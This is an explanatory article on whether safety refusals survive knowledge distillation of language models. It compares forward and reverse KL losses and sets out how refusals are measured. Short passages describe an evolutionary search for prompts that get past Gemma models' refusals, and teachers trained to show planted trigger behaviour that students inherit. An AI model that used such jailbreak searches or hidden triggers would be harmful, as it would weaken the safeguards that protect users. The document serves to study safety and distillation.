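# Does safety behaviour survive knowledge distillation? Forward KL, reverse KL and what a small student model inherits from its teacher

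## Distillation, refusal and three ways safety can survive

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and less capable, but it takes less computing power to run and may fit on a laptop or a phone. Developers of language models now commonly use distillation to produce the small members of a model family. They also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. Distillation copies a teacher only approximately, so anyone who releases or uses a small model has reason to ask whether it refuses the same requests as its teacher.

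Whether safety behaviour survives distillation may depend partly on the loss, the measure of difference between student and teacher that training reduces. Of two common losses, forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. Testing whether the choice between them determines what happens to refusals requires a definition of survival, and experiments in this field use at least three.

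### Next-token probabilities, logits and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

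pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, normally 1. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Distillation Scaling Laws*).

Suppose a user asks for something harmful and only three tokens are likely to open the reply: "I" (on the way to "I can't help with that"), "Sure" and "Here", with logits of 4, 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. At temperature 2 they are about 63%, 23% and 14%, because a higher temperature flattens the distribution. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would open with "I" every time. Sampling at temperature 1, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, would open with "Sure" or "Here" in roughly one reply out of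 six, and a reply that opens with "Sure" tends to go on to comply. The same model can therefore look entirely safe or somewhat unsafe depending on which decoding method the tester uses.

### Distilling from probabilities and distilling from text

The modern form of the method goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who worked with classifiers of images and speech. Their starting point was that a trained network's probabilities for the wrong answers hold information. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far larger chance of that than of passing for a carrot. An ordinary training label tells the student only the right answer. Hinton and his co-authors gave the student the teacher's whole distribution instead, which they called soft targets, and trained it to minimise the cross-entropy

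L = −Σₖ p(k) log q(k)

where p is the teacher's distribution and q the student's. Since the teacher does not change during training, minimising this quantity amounts to minimising forward KL. Many of the interesting probabilities are tiny (a particular handwritten 2 might have one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7), so they raised the temperature in both networks during training and set the student's back to 1 afterwards.

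On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft targets at temperature 20, it made 74. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still missed only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and once they had corrected a single bias term, it recognised 98.6% of them. It had learned about a digit it had never seen from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. By analogy, a language model might learn something about refusing from text that contains no harmful requests. The analogy is loose, since a classifier with ten outputs is very different from a chat model, but it does mean that looking through the training prompts is not enough to rule out inheritance.

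Text raises a problem that digits do not, because the output is a long sequence of choices. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) compared two approaches to this problem in machine translation. In the word-level approach, the student matches the teacher's distribution at each position of the sentences in the training set. The sequence-level approach aims to match the teacher's distribution over complete sentences. There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so Kim and Rush replaced that distribution with a single output. They trained a teacher, ran it over the training inputs and kept its best-scoring output for each, then trained the student on those outputs as if a human translator had written them. (They write q for the teacher and p for the student, the reverse of the notation here.) Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little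 loss of quality, although the single output was a crude approximation, holding on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German and English.

Logit distillation, as the term is used today, descends from word-level distillation and trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Sequence distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, which is now often sampled at random rather than chosen as the best-scoring output. Logit distillation gives the student more information about the teacher. In the example with three opening tokens, one sampled reply contains only one opening, which will be "I" about five times in six, while logit distillation provides all three probabilities (84, 11 and 4%) at once, along with the probabilities at every later position. A student trained on sampled text can recover such proportions only from many replies to similar prompts,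 and if the training prompts never touch on anything harmful, it may not see a single refusal.

Sequence distillation needs only text, so it works through a commercial interface and between models with different vocabularies. Logit distillation needs the teacher's probabilities and, in its plain form, a shared vocabulary. In logit distillation, a developer compares the teacher's and student's distributions on text that either model can generate. Training on the student's own text is called on-policy.

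### How developers make small models now

A language model usually learns first to predict the next token in an enormous body of text (pre-training), and then to follow instructions as an assistant (post-training). Distillation can happen at either stage, but models mostly learn to refuse requests during post-training.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using distillation in both pre-training and post-training for a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In pre-training, the developers sample 256 of the 262,000 vocabulary entries at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. They set the probabilities of all other entries to zero, rescale those of the sampled entries, and train the student on the result with cross-entropy. In post-training, the student learns from a large instruction-tuned teacher, along with a phase of reinforcement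 learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. One objective of that phase is to reduce harmfulness. Google DeepMind also reports using supervised fine-tuning (further training on example replies) and reinforcement learning from human feedback to directly counter undesirable behaviour. The report does not give the order of all these steps, but it does show that Gemma 3 received safety training in addition to anything it inherited from its teacher.

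Less is publicly documented about the next generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both stages as similar to those of Gemma 3 and does not mention distillation. It refers to "train-time mitigations" to bring the models into line with company safety policy, and claims large safety gains over Gemma 3 "while keeping unjustified refusals low", but gives no figures for either claim.

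Tests of finished models can show that safety changed between generations without showing why. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), an evolutionary search for prompts that get past a model's refusals succeeded 14.7 percentage points more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2, and then 21.3 points less often against Gemma 4. Possible causes include the addition of image input, a different data mix, a changed recipe for preference training, and greater capability, which may give the search more to find. The researchers did not have the training details needed to choose among them.

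Alibaba's Qwen3 family relies on distillation more openly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), six of its smaller models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, went through "strong-to-weak distillation". The student first trains on replies from larger teachers, then writes its own replies and is trained to match its logits to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The stated aims are reasoning skill and the ability to switch between answering directly and thinking first. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the small models in a later vision-language family. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that only the two largest Qwen3 models followed the long, multi-stage reinforcement learning recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek had publicised. That makes the small Qwen3 models better candidates for inherited refusals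 than Gemma 3, but they may also have been trained on separate safety data.

DeepSeek made its own small models by nearly pure sequence distillation. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company fine-tuned existing Qwen2.5 and Llama models on text from its large reasoning model, R1, instead of running reinforcement learning on each; the Qwen students saw about 800,000 samples. R1 itself had a late stage of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and harmless, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 samples before that late stage, three quarters of them reasoning problems and one quarter general queries. The matching figure suggests that the small models trained on this set. If so, they imitated a version of R1 that had not yet had its harmlessness training, though some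 of the samples for general queries may still have contained refusals.

So a small Gemma 3 model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may do so because its teacher did, because its fine-tuning data included refusals, or because reinforcement learning penalised harmful replies. Some of a DeepSeek student's refusals may also come from the Qwen or Llama model it was built on. Because the finished model looks the same in every case, its refusals don't prove inheritance. Testing for inheritance requires experiments that hold the other causes fixed.

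### How researchers count refusals

A refusal is a reply that declines a harmful request. Over-refusal is declining a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Some technical reports also use "refusal" for a model's admission that it does not know a fact, but that is a matter of accuracy. The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils, so a lower ASR is safer. In work on hidden triggers, an attack succeeds when the model shows the planted behaviour. That behaviour may itself be a refusal, in which case a higher ASR means more refusals.

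An ASR means little unless the test is named. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested the same unmodified model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on four collections of harmful requests. Its ASR was 0% on AdvBench, 36.29% on SORRY-Bench and in between on the other two. This gap can be larger than the effect of any distillation method, so ASR differences are much more informative when the test and the judge are the same.

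Thousands of replies are too many to read, so a program scores them. The simplest program looks for fixed phrases such as "I'm sorry". A second kind is a classifier trained to flag unsafe text, such as Llama Guard, which Budathoki and colleagues used on two of their four collections. A third method is to give a general-purpose language model the request, the reply and a written rubric, and ask it for a verdict. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers to refuse whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then checked whether the students did the same. Their judge agreed with human labels on 49 of 50 replies (98%), which is somewhat reassuring, but with such a small sample the true error rate could still be close to one in ten.

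Judges also differ in what they measure. Some measure whether the reply declined, and others whether it gave harmful help. A reply can do neither, so one that doesn't decline hasn't necessarily given harmful help.

### Retention, transmission and durability

With these measures in hand, "safety survived distillation" can be split into three claims, each of which needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Meaning | Comparison it needs |
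|---|---|---|
| Retention | The student keeps refusals it already had | The same student before and after distillation |
| Transmission | The student acquires refusals from the teacher | Identical students, one taught by the refusing teacher and one by a control teacher |
| Durability | The student's refusals withstand later training | The same distilled student before and after further fine-tuning |

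Retention is the easiest to test, provided that the student refused to begin with. Budathoki's group distilled Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, an instruction-tuned model, using a set of harmless instructions. The student's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 16.04% to 51.36%, a clear failure of retention. When they fine-tuned the same student on the same data without a teacher, its ASR reached 53.18%, so the loss seems to come from the additional training and its format rather than from imitating a teacher. A before-and-after comparison can show that refusals were lost, but a control trained without a teacher is needed to show whether distillation caused the loss.

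Testing for transmission takes more care, because a student can change during distillation for reasons unrelated to the trait in question. A control teacher, as similar as possible to the real one but without its refusals, should train a second copy of the student with the same method and prompts. Mansurov and colleagues used such a control to study test knowledge. They fine-tuned a teacher on questions from GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and then trained a small Qwen3 student only on number sequences that the teacher had generated. The student's score rose from 26.26% to 29.80%, but a student trained the same way by a teacher without the GPQA training rose to 28.28%. More than half of the gain would therefore have happened anyway, and the remaining 1.52 points are probably based on a single training run. They didn't run this control for refusals, where they instead compared each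 student with its own untrained version.

Durability is whether the student stays safe after someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. A low ASR straight after distillation is only limited evidence of durability. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports two distilled students with average ASRs of 1.78% and 0.31%. After the same further fine-tuning, their ASRs rose to nearly the same level, 15.82% and 15.47%.

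Each of the three claims can be true or false regardless of the others. A student may keep its old refusals without learning any from the teacher, or it may learn refusals from the teacher and lose them when it is later trained on a customer's data.

### Hard cases

A student that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Under the definitions, it has retained every refusal, and if the control teacher's student answers normally, the refusals also count as transmitted. But it has lost, or never acquired, a good teacher's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Any claim of retention or transmission therefore needs tests on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, preferably harmless prompts that sound alarming. The trigger experiments include a similar check. In the strongest case, a Gemma student refused 85.5% of prompts with the trigger and only 4% of the same prompts without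 it, so it had learned when the teacher refuses as well as how to refuse. For ordinary refusals, the corresponding figure is the over-refusal rate, and a study that omits it cannot rule out that the student simply refuses more requests of every kind.

Incoherent output is harder to score. Heavy training can damage a small model until it repeats itself or drifts off the subject, and a judge that checks for harmful help will mark this text as safe. The attack success rate then falls because the model can no longer follow requests, although it has neither kept nor acquired refusals. Scoring therefore needs a third category for replies that neither refuse nor comply, and a measure of general ability.

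Budathoki's group faced a milder version of the problem. Students that they had distilled without the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) had lower ASRs than students distilled with it, but were also worse at following instructions, so the lower ASRs might have reflected only weakness. The group gives a counterexample from the Llama family. A student distilled without the template scored 24.75 on their utility measure and had an ASR of 29.81% on the HarmBench collection, while a student fine-tuned with the template and no teacher scored 29.10 and had an ASR of 22.50%. The less able model was the less safe one, so weakness does not always lower the ASR. This weakens the suspicion but does not rule it out, because the two students also differ in training method, and among the distilled students higher utility did go with higher ASR. The utility measure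 is also only a rough guide to whether a model still makes sense, since it counts overlap with a reference answer.

A student can also learn to refuse in different words from its teacher. The teachers in the trigger experiments had learned one fixed refusal sentence and reproduced it almost word for word. A search for that exact sentence found it in 0% of replies from every student under every condition, including the one in which the language-model judge classed 85.5% of replies as refusals. Ignoring capitals and punctuation did not help, and searching for looser phrases such as "I'm sorry" both missed real refusals and flagged replies that were not refusals. On the teachers' replies, the judge and the exact search agreed to within one percentage point, so the judge was probably not mistaking other replies for refusals. These students count as cases of transmission, since what matters to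 a user is that the model declines. The wording may still be a clue to the mechanism, because a student that refuses in its own familiar phrases might be using an ability it already had and have learned from the teacher only a new occasion to use it.

In the last case, the student was safer than its teacher from the start. Developers train their models to different standards, so a small model from a cautious company can easily refuse more than a large one from a lax company. Suppose the student's ASR is 2% before distillation and 6% after, while the teacher's is 10%. If we compare the distilled student only with its teacher, the distillation looks like a success, because the student is still safer. But the student's own ASR has tripled, so retention has failed. Now suppose that a control teacher that never refuses would have left the same student at 9%. Then the real teacher did pass on some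 protection, so there was transmission even though the student became less safe. If the student had stayed at 2% with both teachers, retention would be perfect, but there would be no sign of transmission.

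## Forward and reverse KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is not symmetric, so swapping teacher and student usually changes its value, and a developer can train the student to reduce either version. For a single token, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the two are

forward KL = KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

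reverse KL = KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise.

### What each loss penalises

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability for it. The loss grows without limit as the student's probability approaches zero for any token to which the teacher gives nonzero probability. Tokens that are nearly impossible under the teacher get almost no weight, so a student that wrongly favours one is penalised only indirectly, for having less probability left for other tokens.

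In reverse KL, the student's probabilities are the weights. The loss can grow without limit when the student gives substantial probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher, but omitting a token that is likely under the teacher adds fairly little. Suppose the student gives zero probability to tokens that together hold 30% of the teacher's probability and keeps the rest in proportion. Each remaining token is then 1/0.7 times as likely as under the teacher, so reverse KL is log(1/0.7), or about 0.36, while forward KL is infinite.

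*Exploring and Enhancing the Transfer of Distribution in Knowledge Distillation* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual labels for the two losses by what each one penalises. Forward KL is called mode covering (some authors write "mean seeking") because the student must put some probability on every mode, or peak, of the teacher's distribution. Reverse KL is called mode seeking because a student that cannot match every peak gets a lower loss by concentrating on one.

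The same definitions apply to whole replies. Because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the divergence splits into steps. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove the result for both directions:

KL(p‖q) over replies = average, over replies the teacher writes, of Σₜ KL(pₜ‖qₜ)

KL(q‖p) over replies = average, over replies the student writes, of Σₜ KL(qₜ‖pₜ)

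Here pₜ and qₜ are the two models' distributions for token t, given the tokens before it. The text always comes from the model named first. If the teacher opens with "I" 84% of the time and the student 1% of the time, everything that follows "I" has a weight of 84% in forward KL and 1% in reverse KL. In practice, most developers define the loss token by token and choose the source of the text separately, which Zucchet and Linderman recommend.

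### The gradients

Training moves each of the student's logits zᵢ against its gradient. For a softmax, the derivative of log qⱼ with respect to zᵢ is 1 − qᵢ if j = i and −qᵢ otherwise. In forward KL, only −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ depends on the student. Its derivative is −pᵢ + qᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ, and the teacher's probabilities add up to one, so

∂KL(p‖q)/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

In reverse KL, q appears twice, as the weight and inside the logarithm. The change inside the logarithm contributes qᵢ − qᵢ = 0. The change in the weights contributes qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − qᵢ Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ), and the last sum is reverse KL itself, so

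∂KL(q‖p)/∂zᵢ = qᵢ (log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − KL(q‖p))

With forward KL, the gradient on a token's logit is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token. With reverse KL, it depends on how much the student overestimates the token's probability relative to the teacher, compared with its average overestimate. This difference is multiplied by the student's probability for the token, so reverse KL hardly changes the logit of a token the student almost never produces.

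The three opening tokens from the earlier example show the difference. A negative gradient means that training raises the logit.

| | "I" | "Sure" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Student A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Forward gradient for A | −0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Reverse gradient for A | −0.43 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Student B | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Forward gradient for B | −0.83 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
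| Reverse gradient for B | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

For student A, the two losses push in the same directions with similar force. Student B is much further from the teacher, yet reverse KL barely moves it. Student B gives "I" so little probability that the factor qᵢ nearly cancels the push, and it overrates "Sure" and "Here" by similar factors (six and seven), so both are close to the average. Forward KL pushes "I" up about 13 times as hard as reverse KL does. *ToDi* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that forward KL gives the stronger gradient where the student's probability is too low, and reverse KL where it is too high. The rule is only approximate for the logits, as the "I" column for student A shows, but it describes student B's problem well.

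### A teacher with two peaks

The standard illustration of mode covering and mode seeking uses bell curves instead of tokens. The teacher is a distribution over the number line with two narrow peaks, one at −3 with 70% of the probability and one at +3 with 30%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The student is a single bell curve with an adjustable mean and standard deviation.

Forward KL is lowest when the student has the same mean and variance as the teacher. The mean is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.2. The variance is 0.25 from the width of each peak plus 7.56 from the distance between them, so the standard deviation is about 2.8. The student's highest point is then between the peaks, where the teacher has almost no probability. Under reverse KL, the student fits one peak and matches its width. It misses either 30% or 70% of the teacher's probability, so the reverse KL is log(1/0.7) or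 log(1/0.3) respectively.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve, mean −1.2, standard deviation 2.8 | 1.11 | 5.7 |
| Narrow curve on the heavier peak | 21 | 0.36 |
| Narrow curve on the lighter peak | 50 | 1.20 |

Both narrow curves are local minima of reverse KL. To get from the lighter peak to the heavier one without changing width, the student would have to pass through the middle, where reverse KL is about 14. Gradient descent lowers the loss as it goes, so a student that starts near the lighter peak stays there, even though reverse KL is lower at the heavier peak. Forward KL has only one minimum in this example, and the student reaches it from any starting point.

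### Why token distributions are different

A version of this picture with three peaks helped make reverse KL popular for language models. It appears in Gu, Dong and colleagues' 2024 paper on their distillation method, MiniLLM. Their argument, as later authors summarise it, is that a small student cannot copy everything a large model might write, so it should concentrate on the teacher's main modes and not waste capacity on a long tail of rare variants.

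Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that the picture assumes continuous distributions and a student with a single peak, and that neither assumption holds here. A language model's next-token distribution is discrete, and a softmax can give it any number of peaks, so the student doesn't have to choose among the teacher's peaks.

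They support this with a short proof. Training stops when every gradient is zero. For forward KL, that means qᵢ = pᵢ for every token. For reverse KL, since a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every token, and so must the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ. Because both sets of probabilities add up to one, that ratio is one. Both losses therefore have the same optimum, where the student matches the teacher. In a test on artificial distributions, Wu and colleagues started two students from the same point and trained one with each loss. After 200 passes, both had matched the teacher, whatever the shape of its distribution.

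According to Wu and colleagues, forward and reverse KL differ in practice in what the student learns first. Forward KL gives most weight to tokens with a high teacher probability, so the student fits the head of the distribution first. Reverse KL is most sensitive where the teacher's probability is tiny and the student's is not, so the student fits the tail first. Developers rarely train a language model long enough for the two to converge to the same result. Wu and colleagues report that MiniLLM used 10 to 20 passes over its data.

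If the two losses teach different parts of the distribution early on, combining them should help. Wu's group distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a 120-million-parameter one, and a LLaMA model into the smaller TinyLLaMA, using instructions with written answers. They scored both students on three test sets with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer appears in the same order in the model's reply. An equal mixture of the losses beat each loss used alone in four of the six comparisons. A mixture that gave forward KL more weight when the student fitted the head worse, and reverse KL more weight when it fitted the tail worse, won all six. Reversing those weights made the GPT-2 student worse on every test set.

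A later experiment did not reproduce this result. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, ran the same adaptive mixture with GPT-2 models of similar sizes on the same three tests. At temperature 1, it averaged 18.43, the lowest of the seven losses they compared at that temperature, while plain forward KL averaged 19.70. The claim about heads and tails follows from the formulas and may well be right, but it is less clear whether anyone can reliably exploit it.

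The proof also covers only a single distribution whose logits can move freely, whereas a real student has to produce millions of distributions from one set of weights. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) raises this objection to the claim of equivalence, which holds only if the student has enough capacity and training reaches the global optimum. Neither is likely when the vocabulary is large and the student is much smaller than the teacher. Forward KL then requires the student to match the teacher over the entire tail, while reverse KL can be low even if the student fits most of the less likely tokens badly.

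Training can also go wrong because reverse KL is generally not convex in the softmax logits. Forward KL is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any point where its gradient is zero is optimal. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), a study of reinforcement learning, warns that gradient descent on reverse KL may instead end in a suboptimal mode. For a single token with freely adjustable logits, Wu's proof rules out suboptimal points with zero gradient, but there are still long flat stretches, such as the one where student B is stuck. When contexts share weights, these suboptimal points can occur again. The bell curve is therefore a poor model of a token distribution, but it does capture what happens when a student lacks the flexibility to match its teacher.

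### What each loss does to entropy

Zucchet and Linderman studied that situation directly. They measured entropy, H(q) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. A model with low entropy gives much the same reply every time.

For forward KL they obtain an exact result. When training has converged, multiplying all the logits by a number slightly above or below one cannot reduce the loss any further. Given the gradient qᵢ − pᵢ, this means that Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ averages to zero over the training contexts. Within each context, zᵢ differs from log qᵢ only by a constant, so Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ and Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ have the same average. Rearranged, this gives, on average,

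H(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the forward KL that remains after training. The same is true of the bell curves. The teacher's entropy is 1.34 and the wide student's is 2.45, and the difference of 1.11 is the forward KL. A student that covers one narrow peak has an entropy of only 0.73.

Reverse KL has no such guarantee. It equals −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ − H(q). Concentrating probability on the teacher's most likely tokens reduces the first term, but spreading it out reduces the second. To test which effect is stronger, Zucchet and Linderman built a toy language model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, in which one weight matrix has to produce the distributions for all contexts. The student's task gets harder with more contexts or a more spread-out teacher distribution.

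Over a wide range of settings, reverse KL left the student with less entropy than the teacher, as the two-peak picture suggests. With few contexts, however, the student could match its teacher, so all losses led to nearly the same entropy. The gradients also agree in this case, because when q is close to p, log(qᵢ/pᵢ) is roughly (qᵢ − pᵢ)/pᵢ, and the reverse gradient reduces to the forward gradient, qᵢ − pᵢ. With too many contexts, or a very spread-out teacher, reverse KL left the student with more entropy than the teacher. The first term is then almost flat, because no token is much better than another, so the second term dominates. The theory doesn't predict exactly where this switch happens.

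The researchers then tested the entropy rule on real models. It held closely for OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on the data each model had last trained on. The rule applies there because ordinary next-token training is forward KL with an unseen teacher, the source of the text. They also distilled Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems, using both losses on text from the teacher and on text from the student. In all cases, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the text had an effect two to three times smaller, with student text raising entropy slightly. Each curve comes from a single training run, but the pattern is the same across all three teachers and both sources of text. Reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's in their experiments with real models, so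 the upper end of the toy model's range may seldom matter in practice.

In self-distillation, a model's entropy can keep falling from one round to the next. In one form of the method, the teacher is a copy of the student that has also seen feedback on how to solve the task. The feedback makes the teacher more certain, and the student trained to match it becomes the basis of the next teacher. When Zucchet and Linderman trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on chemistry questions this way, its entropy collapsed under reverse KL but stayed stable under an equal mix of forward and reverse KL. They also found that an earlier paper on self-distillation reports reverse KL while its code uses forward KL, which is a reason for some caution about published comparisons.

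### Which loss makes the better student

In pretraining, the clearest comparison favours forward KL. Busbridge and colleagues used web text to distil a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters into a student with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on such text was 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. That gap is large, equivalent to choosing among 11 equally likely tokens on average rather than 15. Since forward KL also takes slightly less compute, Busbridge and colleagues recommend it.

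But cross-entropy on text is a test of coverage. It penalises a student for giving low probability to the next token in real text, just as forward KL penalises it for giving low probability to tokens the teacher considers likely. A student that had dropped many rare but legitimate continuations would score badly even if everything it wrote were excellent. The result comes from one pair of models, and it is better evidence of how well the student predicts text than of how well it writes.

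Pretraining results look different on another measure. In *Choosy Babies Need One Coach*, Shi, Matusevych and Nissim (2024) pretrained a student with 58 million parameters on a small collection of child-appropriate text and tested its grammar, language understanding and world knowledge. Across four pairs of runs matched on data and number of teachers, forward KL had the higher overall average in two pairs and reverse KL in the other two, each time by less than three points. The reverse KL runs also mixed the student's logits into the teacher's, so even these small gaps may have other causes.

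Most of the case for reverse KL comes from instruction data. Shi and colleagues credit MiniLLM with success in following instructions and generating long text. Students in this setting are usually scored by ROUGE-L on replies they have written. One good reply is enough for a high score, so a student isn't penalised for forgetting other good replies. But a student that spreads its probability too widely will sometimes pick a token that makes no sense and then have to continue from it. The starting point also differs, since these students have already been pretrained, and they are often much smaller than their teachers (120 million parameters against 1.5 billion in the GPT-2 experiments). MiniLLM's gains and the scaling-law result can therefore both be correct.

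It is unclear how much of MiniLLM's gain comes from reverse KL, because the method also trains on text sampled from the student and uses an additional pretraining corpus. Wu's group left MiniLLM out of their comparison because of that corpus. When they changed only the loss, the gap between forward and reverse KL was small. Reverse KL scored higher in five of six comparisons, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points, and forward KL scored 0.8 points higher in the sixth.

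Luong and Chen found a much larger gap, also using a fixed dataset and no text generated by the student. Their small GPT-2 averaged 19.70 across three tests with forward KL and 23.21 with reverse KL. Wu's averages were 19.79 and 19.95. The forward scores are almost identical, but the reverse scores differ by more than three points, even though the loss, models and tests were nominally the same. Training details evidently matter at least as much as the direction of the divergence.

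Temperature is one such detail. Luong and Chen point out that most comparisons of the two losses for language models keep it at 1, where a confident teacher gives nearly all its probability to one token and forward KL carries little information about the rest. They raised the temperature of both teacher and student during training and chose the best setting for each loss. The score with forward KL rose from 19.70 to 25.53, overtaking reverse KL, which improved only from 23.21 to 23.70. With a larger pair of OPT models, both scores rose a lot, and forward KL's was slightly higher, at 29.08 against 28.63.

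The formulas partly explain the asymmetry. A higher temperature changes the target probabilities in forward KL. The reverse gradient depends on differences between the teacher's and student's logits, which temperature mostly rescales. At very high temperatures the two gradients become identical, and both losses train the student to match the teacher's logits.

Busbridge's group, however, found that temperature 1 worked best in pretraining and that values above 3 made students worse. They argue that ordinary text has many valid continuations, so the teacher's unaltered probabilities already contain the information a higher temperature is supposed to bring out. The teacher may be much more certain on instruction data with one written answer per question. If so, the usual comparison at temperature 1 is fair for pretraining but puts forward KL at a disadvantage on instruction data.

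## Skew KL, Jensen–Shannon and other f-divergences

Forward KL becomes infinite when the student gives zero probability to a token the teacher could produce, and reverse KL becomes infinite when the student could produce a token to which the teacher gives zero probability. Several newer losses reduce one or both of these penalties. Most are f-divergences, a family of divergences defined by one general formula.

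### The f-divergence family

An f-divergence has the form

D_f(p‖q) = Σᵢ qᵢ f(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio t = pᵢ/qᵢ is above one for a token that the student underrates and below one for a token that it overrates, so the shape of f sets the price of each error. In the table, "dropping" means that the student gives no probability to a token the teacher uses, with the cost per unit of teacher probability. "Inventing" means that the student gives probability to a token that has none under the teacher, with the cost per unit of student probability.

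| Loss | f(t) | Dropping | Inventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t log t | unlimited | 0 |
| Reverse KL | −log t | 0 | unlimited |
| Skew forward KL | t log(t / (αt + 1 − α)) | log(1/α) | 0 |
| Skew reverse KL | −log(α + (1 − α)t) | 0 | log(1/α) |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ t log(2t / (1 + t)) + ½ log(2 / (1 + t)) | ½ log 2 | ½ log 2 |
| Total variation | ½ \|t − 1\| | ½ | ½ |

The zeros cover only the direct cost, since a student that invents a token under forward KL still pays indirectly.

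Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 is the midpoint of the two models' distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Both measures are bounded and symmetric, so they penalise the student equally for dropping outputs the teacher gives and for adding outputs the teacher doesn't.

### How mixing changes the loss and its gradient

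Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *DistiLLM*, adapted an older measure, the skew divergence, to language models. It mixes a little of the first distribution into the second before comparing them:

skew forward KL = KL(p‖αp + (1 − α)q)

skew reverse KL = KL(q‖αq + (1 − α)p)

With α = 0, these are the ordinary losses. With α = 0.1, skew forward KL compares the teacher with a blend of 90% student and 10% teacher. The blend never gives a token less than a tenth of the teacher's probability, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 10 and the loss is at most log 10, or about 2.30. The same argument applies to skew reverse KL.

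Mixing does not change the ideal student. *SelecTKD* (2025) shows that skew forward KL is lowest when the blend equals the teacher's distribution, which for any α below one happens only if q = p. As with plain forward and reverse KL, the losses produce different students when the student is too small to match the teacher or training stops early.

Ko and colleagues argue for mixing mainly because it keeps gradients stable. The derivative of forward KL with respect to the student's probability for a token is −pᵢ/qᵢ, which grows without limit in size as qᵢ approaches zero. With mixing, the derivative becomes −(1 − α)pᵢ/mᵢ, where mᵢ is the blend's probability for the token. Its size never exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is 9 when α is 0.1.

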